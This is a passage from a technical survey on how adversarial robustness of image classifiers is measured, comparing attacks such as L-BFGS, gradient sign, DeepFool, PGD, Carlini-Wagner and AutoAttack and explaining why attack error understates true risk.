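The loss is low when the network gives label l a high probability, and the constant c sets how heavily the search is penalized for moving away from x. With a small c, the search moves far from x to make the network confident in l, while with a large c it barely moves and the label stays the same. The shortest successful change therefore comes from the largest c at which the label still changes to l. (The paper describes looking for the smallest c, which would be right if c multiplied the loss instead.) For each value of c, the paper minimizes the expression with L-BFGS, a general-purpose method that estimates a function's curvature from its recent gradients.

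If the loss is convex in the pixels, as it is for a linear classifier with the usual loss, this procedure finds the closest error with the chosen label. A deep network's loss is not convex, and the search may miss a closer error. It still returns a real error, so the distance it reports can be too large but never too small.

They summarized the results by the average distortion. For one image with n pixels, the distortion is

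√( Σ (x′ᵢ − xᵢ)² / n ),

a typical change per pixel. It equals the L2 norm divided by √n. MNIST images have 784 pixels, so a distortion of 0.058 is an L2 distance of 0.058 × √784 = 1.62. The table converts their other MNIST results in the same way. The weight penalty is a term in training that discourages large weights.

| Classifier | Test error | Average distortion | Average L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
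| Linear, weight penalty 0.0001 | 7.4% | 0.062 | 1.74 |
| Linear, weight penalty 0.01 | 9.4% | 0.1 | 2.80 |
| Linear, weight penalty 1 | 20% | 0.14 | 3.92 |
| Network, two layers of 100 units | 1.64% | 0.058 | 1.62 |
| Network, two layers of 200 units | 1.54% | 0.065 | 1.82 |
| Autoencoder with a linear classifier on top | 1.9% | 0.086 | 2.41 |

The least accurate classifier has the largest distance. It misclassifies a fifth of unchanged test images, yet an adversary has to move its inputs, on average, more than twice as far as those of either two-layer network. The true gap may be wider, because the search can overestimate the networks' distances.

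Average distance penalizes clean errors only lightly. An input that the classifier already gets wrong has distance zero, so failing on a fifth of inputs lowers the average by about a fifth. Somewhat larger distances on the other inputs can easily make up for this. Anyone who reports an average distance should also report the clean error.

### One step to a fixed limit

Goodfellow and colleagues set the limit first and asked for the most harmful change within it. Let J(x) be the training loss on an input x with its correct label, and let g be the gradient of J with respect to the pixels. For a small change η,

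J(x + η) ≈ J(x) + g₁η₁ + g₂η₂ + … + gₙηₙ.

Under an L-infinity limit, each ηᵢ can take any value from −ε to ε, whatever the others do, so we can maximize the sum one term at a time. The best choice is +ε where the gradient is positive and −ε where it is negative:

η = ε · sign(g).

The fast gradient sign attack changes each pixel by ε in the direction that increases the loss. This raises the approximate loss by ε times the sum of the absolute gradients. For three pixels with gradient (3, −0.5, 0.1) and ε = 0.1, the attack changes the pixels by +0.1, −0.1 and +0.1, and the predicted rise is 0.36. The last pixel contributes only 0.01 of that but moves as far as the first, because the L-infinity norm measures only the largest change, so moving the other pixels by the same amount doesn't increase the distance. The attack needs only one gradient, which takes about as much computation as one training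 step, while L-BFGS needs many gradients.

The attack is exact for logistic regression, which computes a score w·x + b and turns it into a probability. With label y = ±1, the loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), where m = y(w·x + b). The loss rises as m falls, so the most harmful change is the one that lowers m the most. Because m is linear in x, the attack finds this change without approximation. It moves each pixel by ε against the label, which lowers m by ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|), the most that any allowed change can. The attack error on a sample is therefore the true share of its inputs that have an error in their ball. Pushing every feature against the label in the 100-feature example was the same move.

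A deep network is approximately linear only near x. On MNIST, ε = 0.25 is a quarter of the range from blank to full ink, so the gradient at x may be a poor guide to the loss after a step of that size. The attack still worked well on undefended networks, including a CIFAR-10 network that misclassified 87.15% of images at ε = 0.1.

Goodfellow and colleagues cut a digit network's error under this one-step attack from 89.4% to 17.9% by training it on attacked images. The trained network's adversarial risk was still higher than 17.9%. It misclassified 19.6% of the attacked images made for the original network, so the one-step attack using its own gradients must have missed some errors. The 19.6% is also only a lower bound on the risk.

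The gradient sign attack doesn't measure the distance to the nearest error, because every change it makes has an L-infinity norm of ε (unless keeping pixels within their valid range makes it smaller), however close that error is.

### DeepFool's relative distance

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, went back to looking for the nearest error but used the linear approximation to get there quickly. With two classes, a network computes a score s(x) and answers according to its sign. DeepFool pretends that the score is linear, with the gradient it has at the current point, and jumps to where the linear score would be zero. In the L2 norm, the shortest such jump is

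r = −s(x) ∇s(x) / ‖∇s(x)‖².

It then computes the gradient at the new point and steps again, repeating until the network's predicted class changes. For a linear classifier, one step is enough.

For a single feature x with score s(x) = x² − 1, starting at x = 3, the nearest boundary is at x = 1, a distance of 2. The score at 3 is 8 and the gradient is 6, so the first step has length 8/6 and lands at 1.67. The next two land at 1.13 and 1.01. Further steps get closer to 1 but never cross it, so the predicted class never changes. DeepFool therefore lengthens the total change by 2%, which here gives 2.04 and crosses the boundary.

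With more than two classes, DeepFool estimates the distance to the boundary with every rival class and moves towards the closest boundary. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that it usually needed fewer than three rounds to change the predicted class. The change it finds is not guaranteed to be the smallest possible.

The average of d(x)/‖x‖ measures distance relative to each image's norm. This makes results easier to compare across images of different sizes and brightness, but the distance-risk identity then applies to balls whose radius is a fraction of each image's norm, so a bright image gets a bigger ball than a faint one. Because d(x) is measured from the network's own prediction rather than the correct label, it uses the prediction-change definition.

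On one MNIST network, the average relative distance in the L2 norm was 0.20 according to DeepFool, 0.25 according to L-BFGS and 1.0 according to the gradient sign attack. The last figure uses the smallest ε at which the attack fooled the network on 90% of images. The comparison is a bit unfair to the gradient sign attack, which also changes pixels that hardly matter and so increases the L2 distance. In the L-infinity norm, for which it was designed, the gap was smaller, with 0.10 for DeepFool and 0.26 for the gradient sign attack. DeepFool took about a tenth of a second per image on that network, and L-BFGS took more than four seconds.

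An imprecise search can also get the direction of a change in robustness wrong. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues retrained a CIFAR-10 network on gradient sign examples and tracked its robustness. The network appeared to improve more when measured with the gradient sign attack than with DeepFool, and the gradient sign measurements did not show that it had become less robust after the first round of retraining.

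### Frequency and severity

Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, defined two statistics of the minimum L-infinity distance, again counting a change of prediction as an error. Adversarial frequency is the share of inputs whose minimum distance is at most ε, which makes it the prediction-change risk. Adversarial severity is the average minimum distance among those inputs alone. A smaller number is worse, since it means that the errors lie closer. Severity is also a property of the risk curve, because it equals

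ε − (1/R(ε)) ∫₀^ε R(t) dt.

For the split model at ε = 0.1, the integral is 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025, so the severity is 0.1 − 0.025/0.5 = 0.05, as expected.

To estimate the distances, they kept the network's ReLUs in the on-off pattern that x produces, which makes the network linear. The region around x with that pattern is a convex shape with flat sides, and inside it the search for the nearest error is a linear program. It minimizes a number t subject to these conditions:

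- no pixel differs from x by more than t;
- every ReLU stays on or off as it is at x;
- the score of a chosen wrong label is at least as high as every other score.

A standard solver finds the exact optimum within the region. To save time, Bastani and colleagues tried only the label the network ranked second. They also began with the equations alone and added an inequality only when a trial solution violated it. This gives the same answer as the full program, in about 1.5 seconds per image instead of more than two minutes.

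The method searches only that one pattern. The nearest error may lie in a neighbouring region or have a different label, so the method again overestimates the distance and underestimates the frequency. Finding exact minimum distances requires searching the other patterns too.

They compared the linear program with the L-BFGS search on LeNet, a small digit network, with a limit of 20 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale. They then retrained the network for one or two rounds on the errors that one of the searches found.

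| Network | Accuracy | Frequency, L-BFGS | Frequency, linear program | Severity, L-BFGS | Severity, linear program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original LeNet | 99.08% | 1.32% | 7.15% | 11.9 | 12.4 |
| Trained on L-BFGS errors, 1 round | 99.14% | 1.02% | 6.89% | 11.0 | 12.3 |
| Trained on L-BFGS errors, 2 rounds | 99.15% | 0.99% | 6.97% | 10.9 | 12.4 |
| Trained on linear program errors, 1 round | 99.17% | 1.18% | 5.40% | 12.8 | 12.2 |
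| Trained on linear program errors, 2 rounds | 99.23% | 1.12% | 5.03% | 12.2 | 11.7 |

On the original network, L-BFGS found errors for 1.32% of test images, the linear program for 7.15%, and the gradient sign attack, with the same limit, for 0.01%. The choice of search therefore affects the estimate more than any difference between the networks does.

After two rounds of training on errors found by L-BFGS, the frequency measured with L-BFGS fell by a quarter, from 1.32% to 0.99%, but the frequency measured with the linear program fell only from 7.15% to 6.97%. Bastani and colleagues describe this as overfitting to the search. An evaluator using only L-BFGS would have called this network the most robust of the five. Training on the linear program's errors lowered both figures, but that network also looks best when measured with the search used to train it, and a third search might have found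 many more errors.

Severity is hard to interpret alone. Suppose that two inputs have minimum distances of 5 and 15, and training raises the second above the limit of 20. The frequency halves, which is an improvement, but the severity drops from 10 to 5, which counts as worse. A similar effect may explain the last row of the table, where the linear program has the lowest frequency but the worst severity. Bastani and colleagues treat frequency as the more important measure and use severity to compare networks with similar frequencies.

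Adversarial severity has since acquired a second meaning. In *Metrics and Methods for Robustness Evaluation of Neural Networks with Generative Models*, Buzhinsky, Nerinovsky and Tripakis (2020) define it as the average minimum distance over all inputs, without the condition. They like this definition because it does not depend on ε. The split model has a severity of 0.05 in the original sense at ε = 0.1, and 0.2 in the later sense.

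On a much larger CIFAR-10 network, the linear program found errors within the limit for 61.5% of images, at an average distance of 2.82 on the 0 to 255 scale. One round of training on those errors lowered the share of vulnerable images only slightly, to 59.6%, but raised the average distance somewhat, to 3.88, so reporting frequency alone would have missed most of the change.

### Measuring the whole curve

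Bastani and colleagues also plotted, for each ε, the number of test images with an error within that distance, which estimates the entire risk curve. Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019) proposed in *Adversarial Robustness Curves* that such curves replace results at a single ε. Researchers were slow to adopt the proposal. Risse and colleagues examined 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three major conferences in 2019 and 2020 and found that 12 reported results at a single ε, five at a few values and five at a thorough range.

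They then measured five small CIFAR-10 networks that differed in their training. The table gives the attack errors under three commonly used L-infinity limits.

| Training method | ε = 1/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 60% | 99% | 100% |
| Training on attacked images | 38% | 68% | 92% |
| Training with a robust loss | 43% | 57% | 73% |
| Wide margins plus attacked images | 42% | 63% | 84% |
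| Wide margins in several norms | 54% | 74% | 91% |

The network trained on attacked images has the lowest error at 1/255 but the highest of the four robust networks at 8/255. These errors come from an iterated form of the gradient sign attack, so each is a lower bound on the risk. The true risk curves could cross elsewhere if the attack was weaker against some networks than others, but a change from 5 points ahead to 19 points behind is hard to attribute to noise.

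A curve can also reveal that a network was trained for one particular limit. Risse and colleagues plotted curves for two networks that other researchers had trained to withstand changes of up to 0.1, one on MNIST and one on pictures of clothing. Both curves changed slope at about 0.1, which could mean that training had pushed the boundary just past the distance used in testing. A score at ε = 0.1 would count such a network as robust, even though slightly larger changes could fool it.

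Each curve covers only one norm. For a single linear classifier this is harmless, because changing the norm only stretches the curve. Göpfert and colleagues show that the distance from an input to a linear boundary is the absolute value of its score divided by a norm of the weights. That norm is the sum of the absolute weights for L-infinity distance, the Euclidean length of the weights for L2, and the largest absolute weight for L1, which adds up the absolute changes to the input. The 100-feature classifier's weights are all 1, so the divisors are 100, 10 and 1, and its risk reaches 50% at distances of 0.2, 2 and 20. The curves of two linear classifiers may cross in one norm but not in another, because each curve stretches by its own factor.

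When the decision boundary is curved, the shape of the error curve can also depend on the norm. Göpfert and colleagues placed points at an L2 distance of exactly 1 from a parabola. The L2 curve jumps from 0% to 100% at ε = 1, while the L1 and L-infinity curves rise in steps because the points' distances from the parabola vary in those norms.

Minimum-distance attacks are well suited to estimating the curve of risk against ε. They find one distance per image, which is enough to estimate the risk at every ε, whereas a fixed-limit attack has to run again for each ε. The distance found is never smaller than the true minimum, so the estimated risk is either exact or too low at each ε.

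To find out how much an attack underestimates the error rate, *AttackBench* (2024) compares attacks under a fixed number of queries, meaning forward and backward passes through the network. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) describes its results for 102 attacks on nine networks. For each image, the benchmark keeps the shortest distance that any attack found. These distances give the best-known curve, and each attack's optimality score measures how close its own curve comes to it.

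The split model shows how the score works. Suppose the best-known distances are 0.05 for half the images and 0.35 for the rest, and an attack finds 0.15 and 0.35. No image remains robust beyond 0.35, so the calculation stops there. An attack that found nothing would leave a rectangle of area 0.35 under the robust accuracy curve. The best-known distances leave 0.2, a reduction of 0.15. This attack leaves 0.25, a reduction of 0.10, so its optimality is 0.10/0.15, or 67%. Testing it only at ε = 0.2 would miss this shortfall, because its attack error there is 50%, equal to the best known. At ε = 0.1, it would find no errors, even though half the images have one.

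Cinà and colleagues found that the software mattered as much as the algorithm. APGD, one of the best attacks, had an optimality of 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one software library and 26% in another. They attribute such differences to details like the number of restarts and the choice of loss function. If a paper names its attack but not the implementation, readers can't tell which of these two versions it used.

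Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, combined complementary minimum-distance attacks into sets and used them to draw curves of robustness against perturbation size for 30 robust networks in four norms. They chose the sets on 17 of the networks and tested them on the other 13. At the perturbation limits that leaderboards use, the largest sets found at least as many errors as AutoAttack on all 13 networks under L2, but on only five under L-infinity. The average L-infinity shortfall was 0.2 percentage points, a small loss given that the sets also provide the rest of the curve.

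They also ranked the networks with AutoAttack over a range of limits. Under L2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks shifted by at least five places in the ranking. Under L-infinity, all ten networks for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, shifted by at least two. But only one pair of L-infinity curves crossed beyond the standard limit, which suggests that most of the reordering in that norm happens at smaller limits, where clean accuracy still strongly affects the ranking.

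Scionis and colleagues propose a Defense Optimality Index to rank the networks without choosing an ε. For each image, they take the largest minimum distance that any of the networks achieves, then draw the robust accuracy curve of an imaginary network with all of these distances. The index is the area under a network's robust accuracy curve divided by the area under the imaginary one. The area under a robust accuracy curve is the average minimum distance, by the distance-risk identity. The index is therefore an average distance, much like the one from 2013, divided by the imaginary network's average.

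Like the average distance, the index can give the same score to models with very different error rates at a given ε. If we test the uniform and split models on the same images, the imaginary network has half its distances at 0.2 and half at 0.35, an average of 0.275. Both models score 0.2/0.275, or 73%, though the uniform model is far better at ε = 0.1 and the split model is far better at ε = 0.3. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that an area hides such differences and advise users to consider which part of the curve matters to them. A ranking also applies to only one norm. The network with the highest L-infinity index on CIFAR-10 ranked 16th of 20 under L2.

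They suggest using the curves to reject weak models early. More searching can only lower a robust accuracy curve, so if a new network's curve after 4,000 queries per image is already below an established network's curve after 12,000, the full test cannot reverse the order. This saves two thirds of the queries on the new network, but it only predicts the result of the full test. The established network's curve is an upper limit on its robust accuracy, and a better attack might bring it below the new network's. All the attacks in their pool follow gradients, and they warn that the curves will be unreliable for networks that obscure their gradients.

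## Running an attack to estimate the risk

An attack's error rate can never exceed the adversarial risk, however the attack chooses its changes. The gap between the two depends on the search, and details such as the step size or loss function can change it greatly.

### Why an attack gives a lower bound

Suppose an attack turns each input x into a changed version a(x). It may use the label, the gradients or pure guesswork, as long as a(x) stays in the ball B(x, ε). Then a(x) is one of the points over which the risk takes its maximum, so

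1{f(a(x)) ≠ y} ≤ max over x′ in B(x, ε) of 1{f(x′) ≠ y}.

When both sides are averaged over random pairs (x, y), the left-hand side becomes the attack error and the right-hand side becomes R(ε). The attack error is therefore at most R(ε), and the robust accuracy is at least 1 − R(ε). The same inequality holds for each input in a test set. An imperfect attack makes a network look more robust than it is. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019) warn in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* that this can create a false sense of security.

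The proof fails if the adversary could not submit a(x) as an input. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) found changes so small that rounding each pixel to one of the 256 levels in an image file could undo them. They therefore counted an attack as successful only if it still worked after rounding.

The proof does not limit how large the shortfall can be. In the 100-feature example with ε = 0.2, the risk is 50%. An attack that moves only the first 50 features against the label lowers the score by 10 instead of 20, so the mean score drops from 20 to 10. The standard deviation is still 10, so the attack error is Φ(−1) = 15.9%. The obscurity, which is the risk minus the attack error, is 34.1 percentage points. An evaluator who saw only the attack error could not tell this classifier from one whose risk is 15.9%.

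Evaluators can run several attacks and count an input as an error if any of them succeeds. The combined error is still a lower bound on the risk. It is at least as high as the best single attack's error, and higher only if another attack succeeds on inputs where that one fails. In the example, an attack that moves only the other 50 features also lowers the score by exactly 10, so it succeeds on the same inputs and the combined error stays at 15.9%.

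### Projected gradient descent

Mądry and colleagues write the training of a robust network as

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where θ stands for the network's parameters, S is the set of allowed changes and L is a surrogate loss. They use cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. Training adjusts θ to lower the average. An attack keeps θ fixed and tries to solve the inner maximum.

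Their method for the inner problem is projected gradient descent (PGD). The name is misleading because the attack uses gradient ascent to increase the loss. With an L-infinity limit, PGD works as follows.

1. Start at a random point in the ball.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point, and move every pixel by a step α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Project the result back into the ball. Any pixel that is now more than ε from its original value goes back to the nearest allowed value, and every pixel stays between 0 and 1.
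4. Repeat the gradient step and the projection a fixed number of times.
5. Restart from new random points, and count the input as an error if any run finds one.

For example, if ε = 0.3, a pixel with an original value of 0.5 can range from 0.2 to 0.8. If a step of 0.05 moves it from 0.78 to 0.83, the projection returns it to 0.8. With an L2 limit, the projection instead shrinks the whole change to length ε if it is longer than ε.

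The gradient sign attack takes one step of size ε from the original input. PGD improves on it by computing a new gradient after every step, so it can follow a loss that curves. In the 100-feature example, the gradient never changes direction, so PGD reaches the exact worst point if it has enough steps.

Mądry and colleagues attacked their robustly trained MNIST network with ε = 0.3 and steps of 0.01. Its clean error was 1.2%.

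| Attack | Steps per run | Runs | Gradients per image | Attack error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient sign | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4.4% |
| PGD | 40 | 1 | 40 | 6.8% |
| PGD | 100 | 1 | 100 | 8.2% |
| PGD | 40 | 20 | 800 | 9.6% |
| PGD | 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 10.7% |

The network is the same in every row. Part of the gain from 100 steps may come from the distance the attack can cover. Forty steps of 0.01 move a pixel by at most 0.4, but the ball is 0.6 wide, so a grey pixel that starts near one edge can't reach the other.

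Because separate runs of PGD ended at similar losses, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much better maxima. Even so, 20 restarts of the 40-step attack raised the error from 6.8% to 9.6%. They also released their networks for a public attack challenge. Gowal and colleagues tuned plain PGD on the MNIST network and reached an error of 11.8%, which showed that PGD, once tuned, was stronger than the original test suggested.

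### Step size, iterations and restarts

An attack with large steps covers the ball quickly but overshoots narrow maxima, while one with small steps may never get far from its starting point. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran PGD for 1,000 iterations with seven fixed step sizes. The loss stopped rising after a few iterations except with very small steps, which gave no better final results, so the number of iterations is a poor guide to an attack's strength.

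Auto-PGD, or APGD, starts with a step of 2ε, the full width of the ball, and reduces it when progress stalls. In a run of 100 iterations, it checks its progress after 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step if fewer than three quarters of the moves since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has not improved since the last check and the step size did not change at that check. After each halving, it continues from the best point so far. The early iterations therefore explore the ball, and the later ones refine the best point found. Each move also uses momentum, which means it keeps some of the previous move's direction.

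With cross-entropy as the loss, APGD did better than the best of six versions of PGD on 32 of 43 networks. Most of the networks on which it did worse had misleading gradients, and on those networks PGD did best with an extreme fixed step size of 2ε.

Gowal and colleagues also found that a popular fixed-step attack, which combines sign steps, cross-entropy loss and a step size of about ε/10, was suboptimal on every dataset and network they had tested over a year. They usually start with Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step for each pixel, and cut the step size tenfold halfway through the run and again at three quarters. These settings still need tuning for each network. They suggest tuning with a single run, then using the remaining computing power for restarts.

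A flat loss curve is not sufficient evidence that an attack has run long enough. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) recorded 20-step PGD runs on small clothing-image classifiers. The average loss rose similarly for two robustly trained networks with substantially different robust accuracies. The step at which each image was first misclassified distinguished the networks more clearly.

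### The Carlini-Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner returned to the search for the nearest error, and replaced cross-entropy with a loss that depends directly on the network's answer. Before a network outputs probabilities, it computes a raw score for each class, called a logit. The class with the highest logit is the answer. Let zᵢ be the logit of class i, and let t be the wrong label that the attacker wants. The attack minimizes

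‖x′ − x‖² + c · max( max over i ≠ t of zᵢ − zₜ, 0 ).

Once class t has the highest logit, the second term is zero and the search only has to make the change smaller.

To keep pixels between 0 and 1, the attack writes each one as (tanh(w) + 1)/2, which lies in that range for every w, and uses Adam to search over w. The error term is multiplied by a constant c. A small c favours short changes, so the attack uses a binary search to find a small c that still produces label t. It also tries several random starting points near the image. Running the attack for every wrong label and keeping the shortest change gives an upper estimate of the minimum distance.

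An accurate estimate can take a lot of computation. When Carlini and Wagner compared loss functions, they allowed 20 values of c with 10,000 steps each, or 200,000 gradients per image and target label. Most of these were unnecessary, since Adam usually came within 5% of its final result in the first 1,000 steps.

That comparison covered seven losses on MNIST. The paper calls cross-entropy the worst, but three others did worse in its results because attacks using them often found no error. Of the four losses that always succeeded, cross-entropy produced the largest changes to the images. For the easiest wrong label, the average L2 distance was 2.46 with cross-entropy and 1.94 with the logit difference.

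*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* attributes the poor performance of cross-entropy to the constant c, which weights the loss against the distance from the original image. On average, the gradient of the loss was about one millionth near the original image but one half near the closest misclassified image. A c large enough to start the search is therefore far too large near the boundary, where the attack ignores distance and overshoots.

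PGD avoids this drawback because its projection enforces the limit, so it needs no such constant. Mądry and colleagues tried the Carlini-Wagner loss inside PGD, and on MNIST it found slightly fewer errors than cross-entropy, 6.0% against 6.8% with 40 steps. But cross-entropy has another weakness that does not depend on c.

### When the highest loss is not an error

Suppose there are three classes, the true one is class 0, and the ball contains points with the following two outputs.

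| Probabilities of classes 0, 1, 2 | Cross-entropy | Best wrong class minus true class | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 | 0.92 | −0.10 | Right |
| 0.45, 0.50, 0.05 | 0.80 | +0.05 | Wrong |

Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the true class, so an attacker who maximizes it chooses the first point and reports that the attack failed. An attacker who maximizes a margin loss, which is the highest wrong class's score minus the true class's score, chooses the second point. The margin is positive exactly when the answer is wrong. Probabilities and logits both work here because they rank the classes in the same order.

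With K classes, a true-class probability above 1/2 guarantees a right answer and one below 1/K guarantees a wrong answer. Between these values, the answer can be right or wrong. With two classes this range disappears, so cross-entropy and the margin reach their maximum at the same point. With ten classes it runs from 10% to 50%, and many points in a ball may have true-class probabilities in that range.

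Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) turned this into a general argument in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, which is also a chapter of Robey's 2024 thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*. The usual surrogate losses are upper bounds on the 0-1 loss. Minimizing an upper bound works for training because it forces the error down, but an attacker should maximize a lower bound, because an upper bound can rise while the error stays at zero. The margin, capped at 1, is such a lower bound, since the 0-1 loss must be 1 whenever the margin is positive.

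Leaving ties aside, the largest margin over all wrong classes and all allowed changes is positive if and only if the ball contains an error. Maximizing the margin is therefore exactly equivalent to the original problem, but in a form that has gradients.

The distinction may not always matter in practice. An attack that checks the network's prediction at every step, as Gowal and colleagues recommend, may reach a misclassified point on its way to a higher loss. It then records the error even if the final point is classified correctly.

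There is some evidence that attacks get stuck this way. In *Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2021) ran PGD on a robustly trained CIFAR-10 network and found failed attacks that had raised the loss as much as successful ones. In the ten failed attacks that raised the loss most, the network had spread its probability over many classes and no wrong class dominated. They call these cases gradient traps.

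Nor does the margin guarantee success, because an attack can still climb to the wrong maximum. Gowal and colleagues illustrate this with a single feature. To put numbers on it, let the adversary change the feature by any δ from −1 to 1, and let the wrong classes' logits minus the true one be

−1 + 0.8δ for class 1, and −1 − 1.2δ for class 2.

Class 1 never overtakes the true class, since its difference is at most −0.2. Class 2 overtakes it at the far left, where the difference for class 2 reaches +0.2. The margin is the larger of the two differences, so its graph is a V with its lowest point at zero. A run that starts to the right of zero moves right and ends at −0.2, so it fails. One random start succeeds half of the time, and at least one of two independent random starts succeeds 75% of the time.

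Gowal and colleagues' remedy, MultiTargeted, runs PGD once for each wrong class, maximizing only that class's logit minus the true class's logit. In the example, the run for class 2 moves left from any starting point and finds the error. They prove that this always works for linear classifiers on a convex perturbation set. In a million random linear problems with three classes, PGD with two starts found 96.2% of the existing errors and MultiTargeted found all of them.

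That guarantee does not hold for deep networks. On the MNIST network from the public challenge, MultiTargeted found slightly fewer errors than Gowal and colleagues' own tuned PGD (11.6% against 11.8%), but it set the record on the corresponding CIFAR-10 network.

Robey and colleagues also built an attack, BETA, that maximizes the margin for one wrong class at a time. Their theorem applies to any network, unlike Gowal and colleagues', but it assumes that the global maximum has been found. On nine robust CIFAR-10 networks, BETA with 30 steps per class gave robust accuracies only 0.03 to 0.17 percentage points above those of AutoAttack, which runs much longer. A class-by-class version of APGD with the same number of steps was as strong as BETA or slightly stronger on all nine, so the results support targeting one class at a time more than they support BETA in particular.

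### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to require no tuning. It combines four attacks with fixed settings and counts an input as an error if any of them succeeds.

| Component | How it searches | Budget per image |
|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | Gradient ascent on cross-entropy | 100 iterations |
| APGD-T | Gradient ascent towards each of nine wrong classes | 100 iterations per class |
| FAB-T | Looks for the shortest change that crosses the boundary with each of nine wrong classes | 100 iterations per class |
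| Square Attack | Random changes, keeping those that help; no gradients | 5,000 queries |

APGD-T uses a new loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR). In its basic form, for an input that the network still gets right, the DLR is

−(true logit − second-highest logit) / (true logit − third-highest logit).

The numerator of the DLR is the margin with its sign reversed, and the denominator removes the effect of scale. Multiplying all logits by 1,000 changes none of the network's answers, but it can make an attack that uses cross-entropy fail. For example, if the logits are 2, 1 and 0, with the true class first, the multiplication brings the true class's probability so close to 1 that a computer rounds it to exactly 1, and the gradient to exactly 0. The DLR is −0.5 both before and after the multiplication.

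Croce and Hein measured how much the loss and the step rule each contribute to an attack's strength. The table gives the average robust accuracy over 43 networks, so lower figures mean stronger attacks.

| Method | Cross-entropy | Logit margin | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with momentum, fixed step of ε/4 | 54.8% | 50.4% | 50.5% |
| APGD | 54.0% | 49.5% | 48.5% |

Replacing cross-entropy lowers the average by four to five points, and replacing the fixed step lowers it by one or two. The average doesn't show the worst failures, which are the main reason for combining attacks. The next table gives robust accuracies for four networks from the same study.

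| Network | APGD-CE | APGD-T | FAB-T | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 90.6% | 90.6% | 93.7% | 88.6% | 88.5% |
| CIFAR-10 defence A | 89.5% | 0% | 0% | 35.8% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 defence B | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |

On the first network, the choice among the three gradient attacks hardly matters. On defence A, an evaluator who used only APGD-CE would have reported almost 90% robust accuracy for a network with no robustness. On defence B, FAB-T found no adversarial examples, since its result of 79.3% equals the clean accuracy. Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, was the most effective single attack on defence B, but the four attacks together found errors that it missed because they succeeded on different images.

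Square Attack was the strongest component, or tied for strongest, on all nine MNIST networks in the study. A network can therefore score well against attacks that use gradients and still make errors that a random search finds. This doesn't refute Mądry and colleagues' conjecture, which concerned gradient-based attacks.

AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original publication for all but one of 49 networks, and the difference exceeded ten points for 13 networks. APGD-T was the most dependable component. The robust accuracy it gave was never more than 12 points above that of the best component, while the gap reached 89 points for APGD-CE, 70 for Square Attack and 59 for FAB-T. Croce and Hein propose AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack.

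### Three parts of the gap

Even a perfect search of the ball would not cover everything an adversary could do. Xia and colleagues therefore start with a broader risk and get from it to the attack error in three steps.

| Risk | What the adversary may use | Which point counts |
|---|---|---|
| R₁ | Every input that looks the same to a person | Any error |
| R₂ | A ball of radius ε | Any error |
| R₃ | A ball of radius ε | The point with the highest surrogate loss |
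| R₄ | A ball of radius ε | The point that a particular search finds |

R₂ is the adversarial risk R(ε), and R₄ is the attack error. The total gap is then

R₁ − R₄ = (R₁ − R₂) + (R₂ − R₃) + (R₃ − R₄).

The three brackets are the effects of the perturbation set, the surrogate loss and the imperfect search. The obscurity is the sum of the last two. Maximizing the margin perfectly would make the effect of the surrogate loss zero, and Xia and colleagues suspect that effect is the only part anyone can eliminate completely.

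They treat each part as an underestimate, but every part except the middle one can be negative. To see this for the third part, suppose a ball contains the two points from the three-class example. The model classifies the point with the highest cross-entropy correctly, so the input adds nothing to R₃. A poor search that stops at the other point finds the error that the surrogate missed, so the input counts in R₄. The first part can be negative because a ball may contain images that people would label differently, as the relabelled MNIST digits showed.

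To measure the parts, Xia and colleagues ran 660 attacks per image on each of five robustly trained CIFAR-10 networks. They combined six perturbation sets, 22 loss functions and five sources of attacks (the network itself and four others whose adversarial examples they reused). An image counted as robust only if the network classified it correctly under every attack in the group. For the network with standard adversarial training, robust accuracy fell as follows.

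| Attacks included | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| L-infinity, cross-entropy, made for this network | 62.3% |
| Adding attacks made for other networks | 61.9% |
| Adding 21 more loss functions | 56.5% |
| Adding L1 changes | 3.5% |
| Adding L2 changes | 3.5% |
| Adding small shifts in the positions of pixels | 0.9% |

Adding the extra losses lowered this network's score by 5.4 points and the other four networks' scores by between 5.1 and 6.1. Some of the drop comes from the number of attempts rather than from the weakness of cross-entropy, because trying 22 losses means making 22 times as many attempts.

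The 53-point drop after the addition of L1 changes is harder to interpret. All five networks had trained against L-infinity changes, so weakness against other kinds of change is expected. But the L1 limit was 30.5, enough to turn ten of an image's 1,024 pixels from black to white, which a person could notice. Xia and colleagues chose each limit as the smallest that brought an undefended network below 1% accuracy, and they offer sample images as evidence that the changes are hard to see. If some of the changed images do look different from the originals, the table overstates the first part of the gap. Even so, the drop is a good reason not to treat 62.3% as the network's general robustness.

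### Speed and strength in recent comparisons

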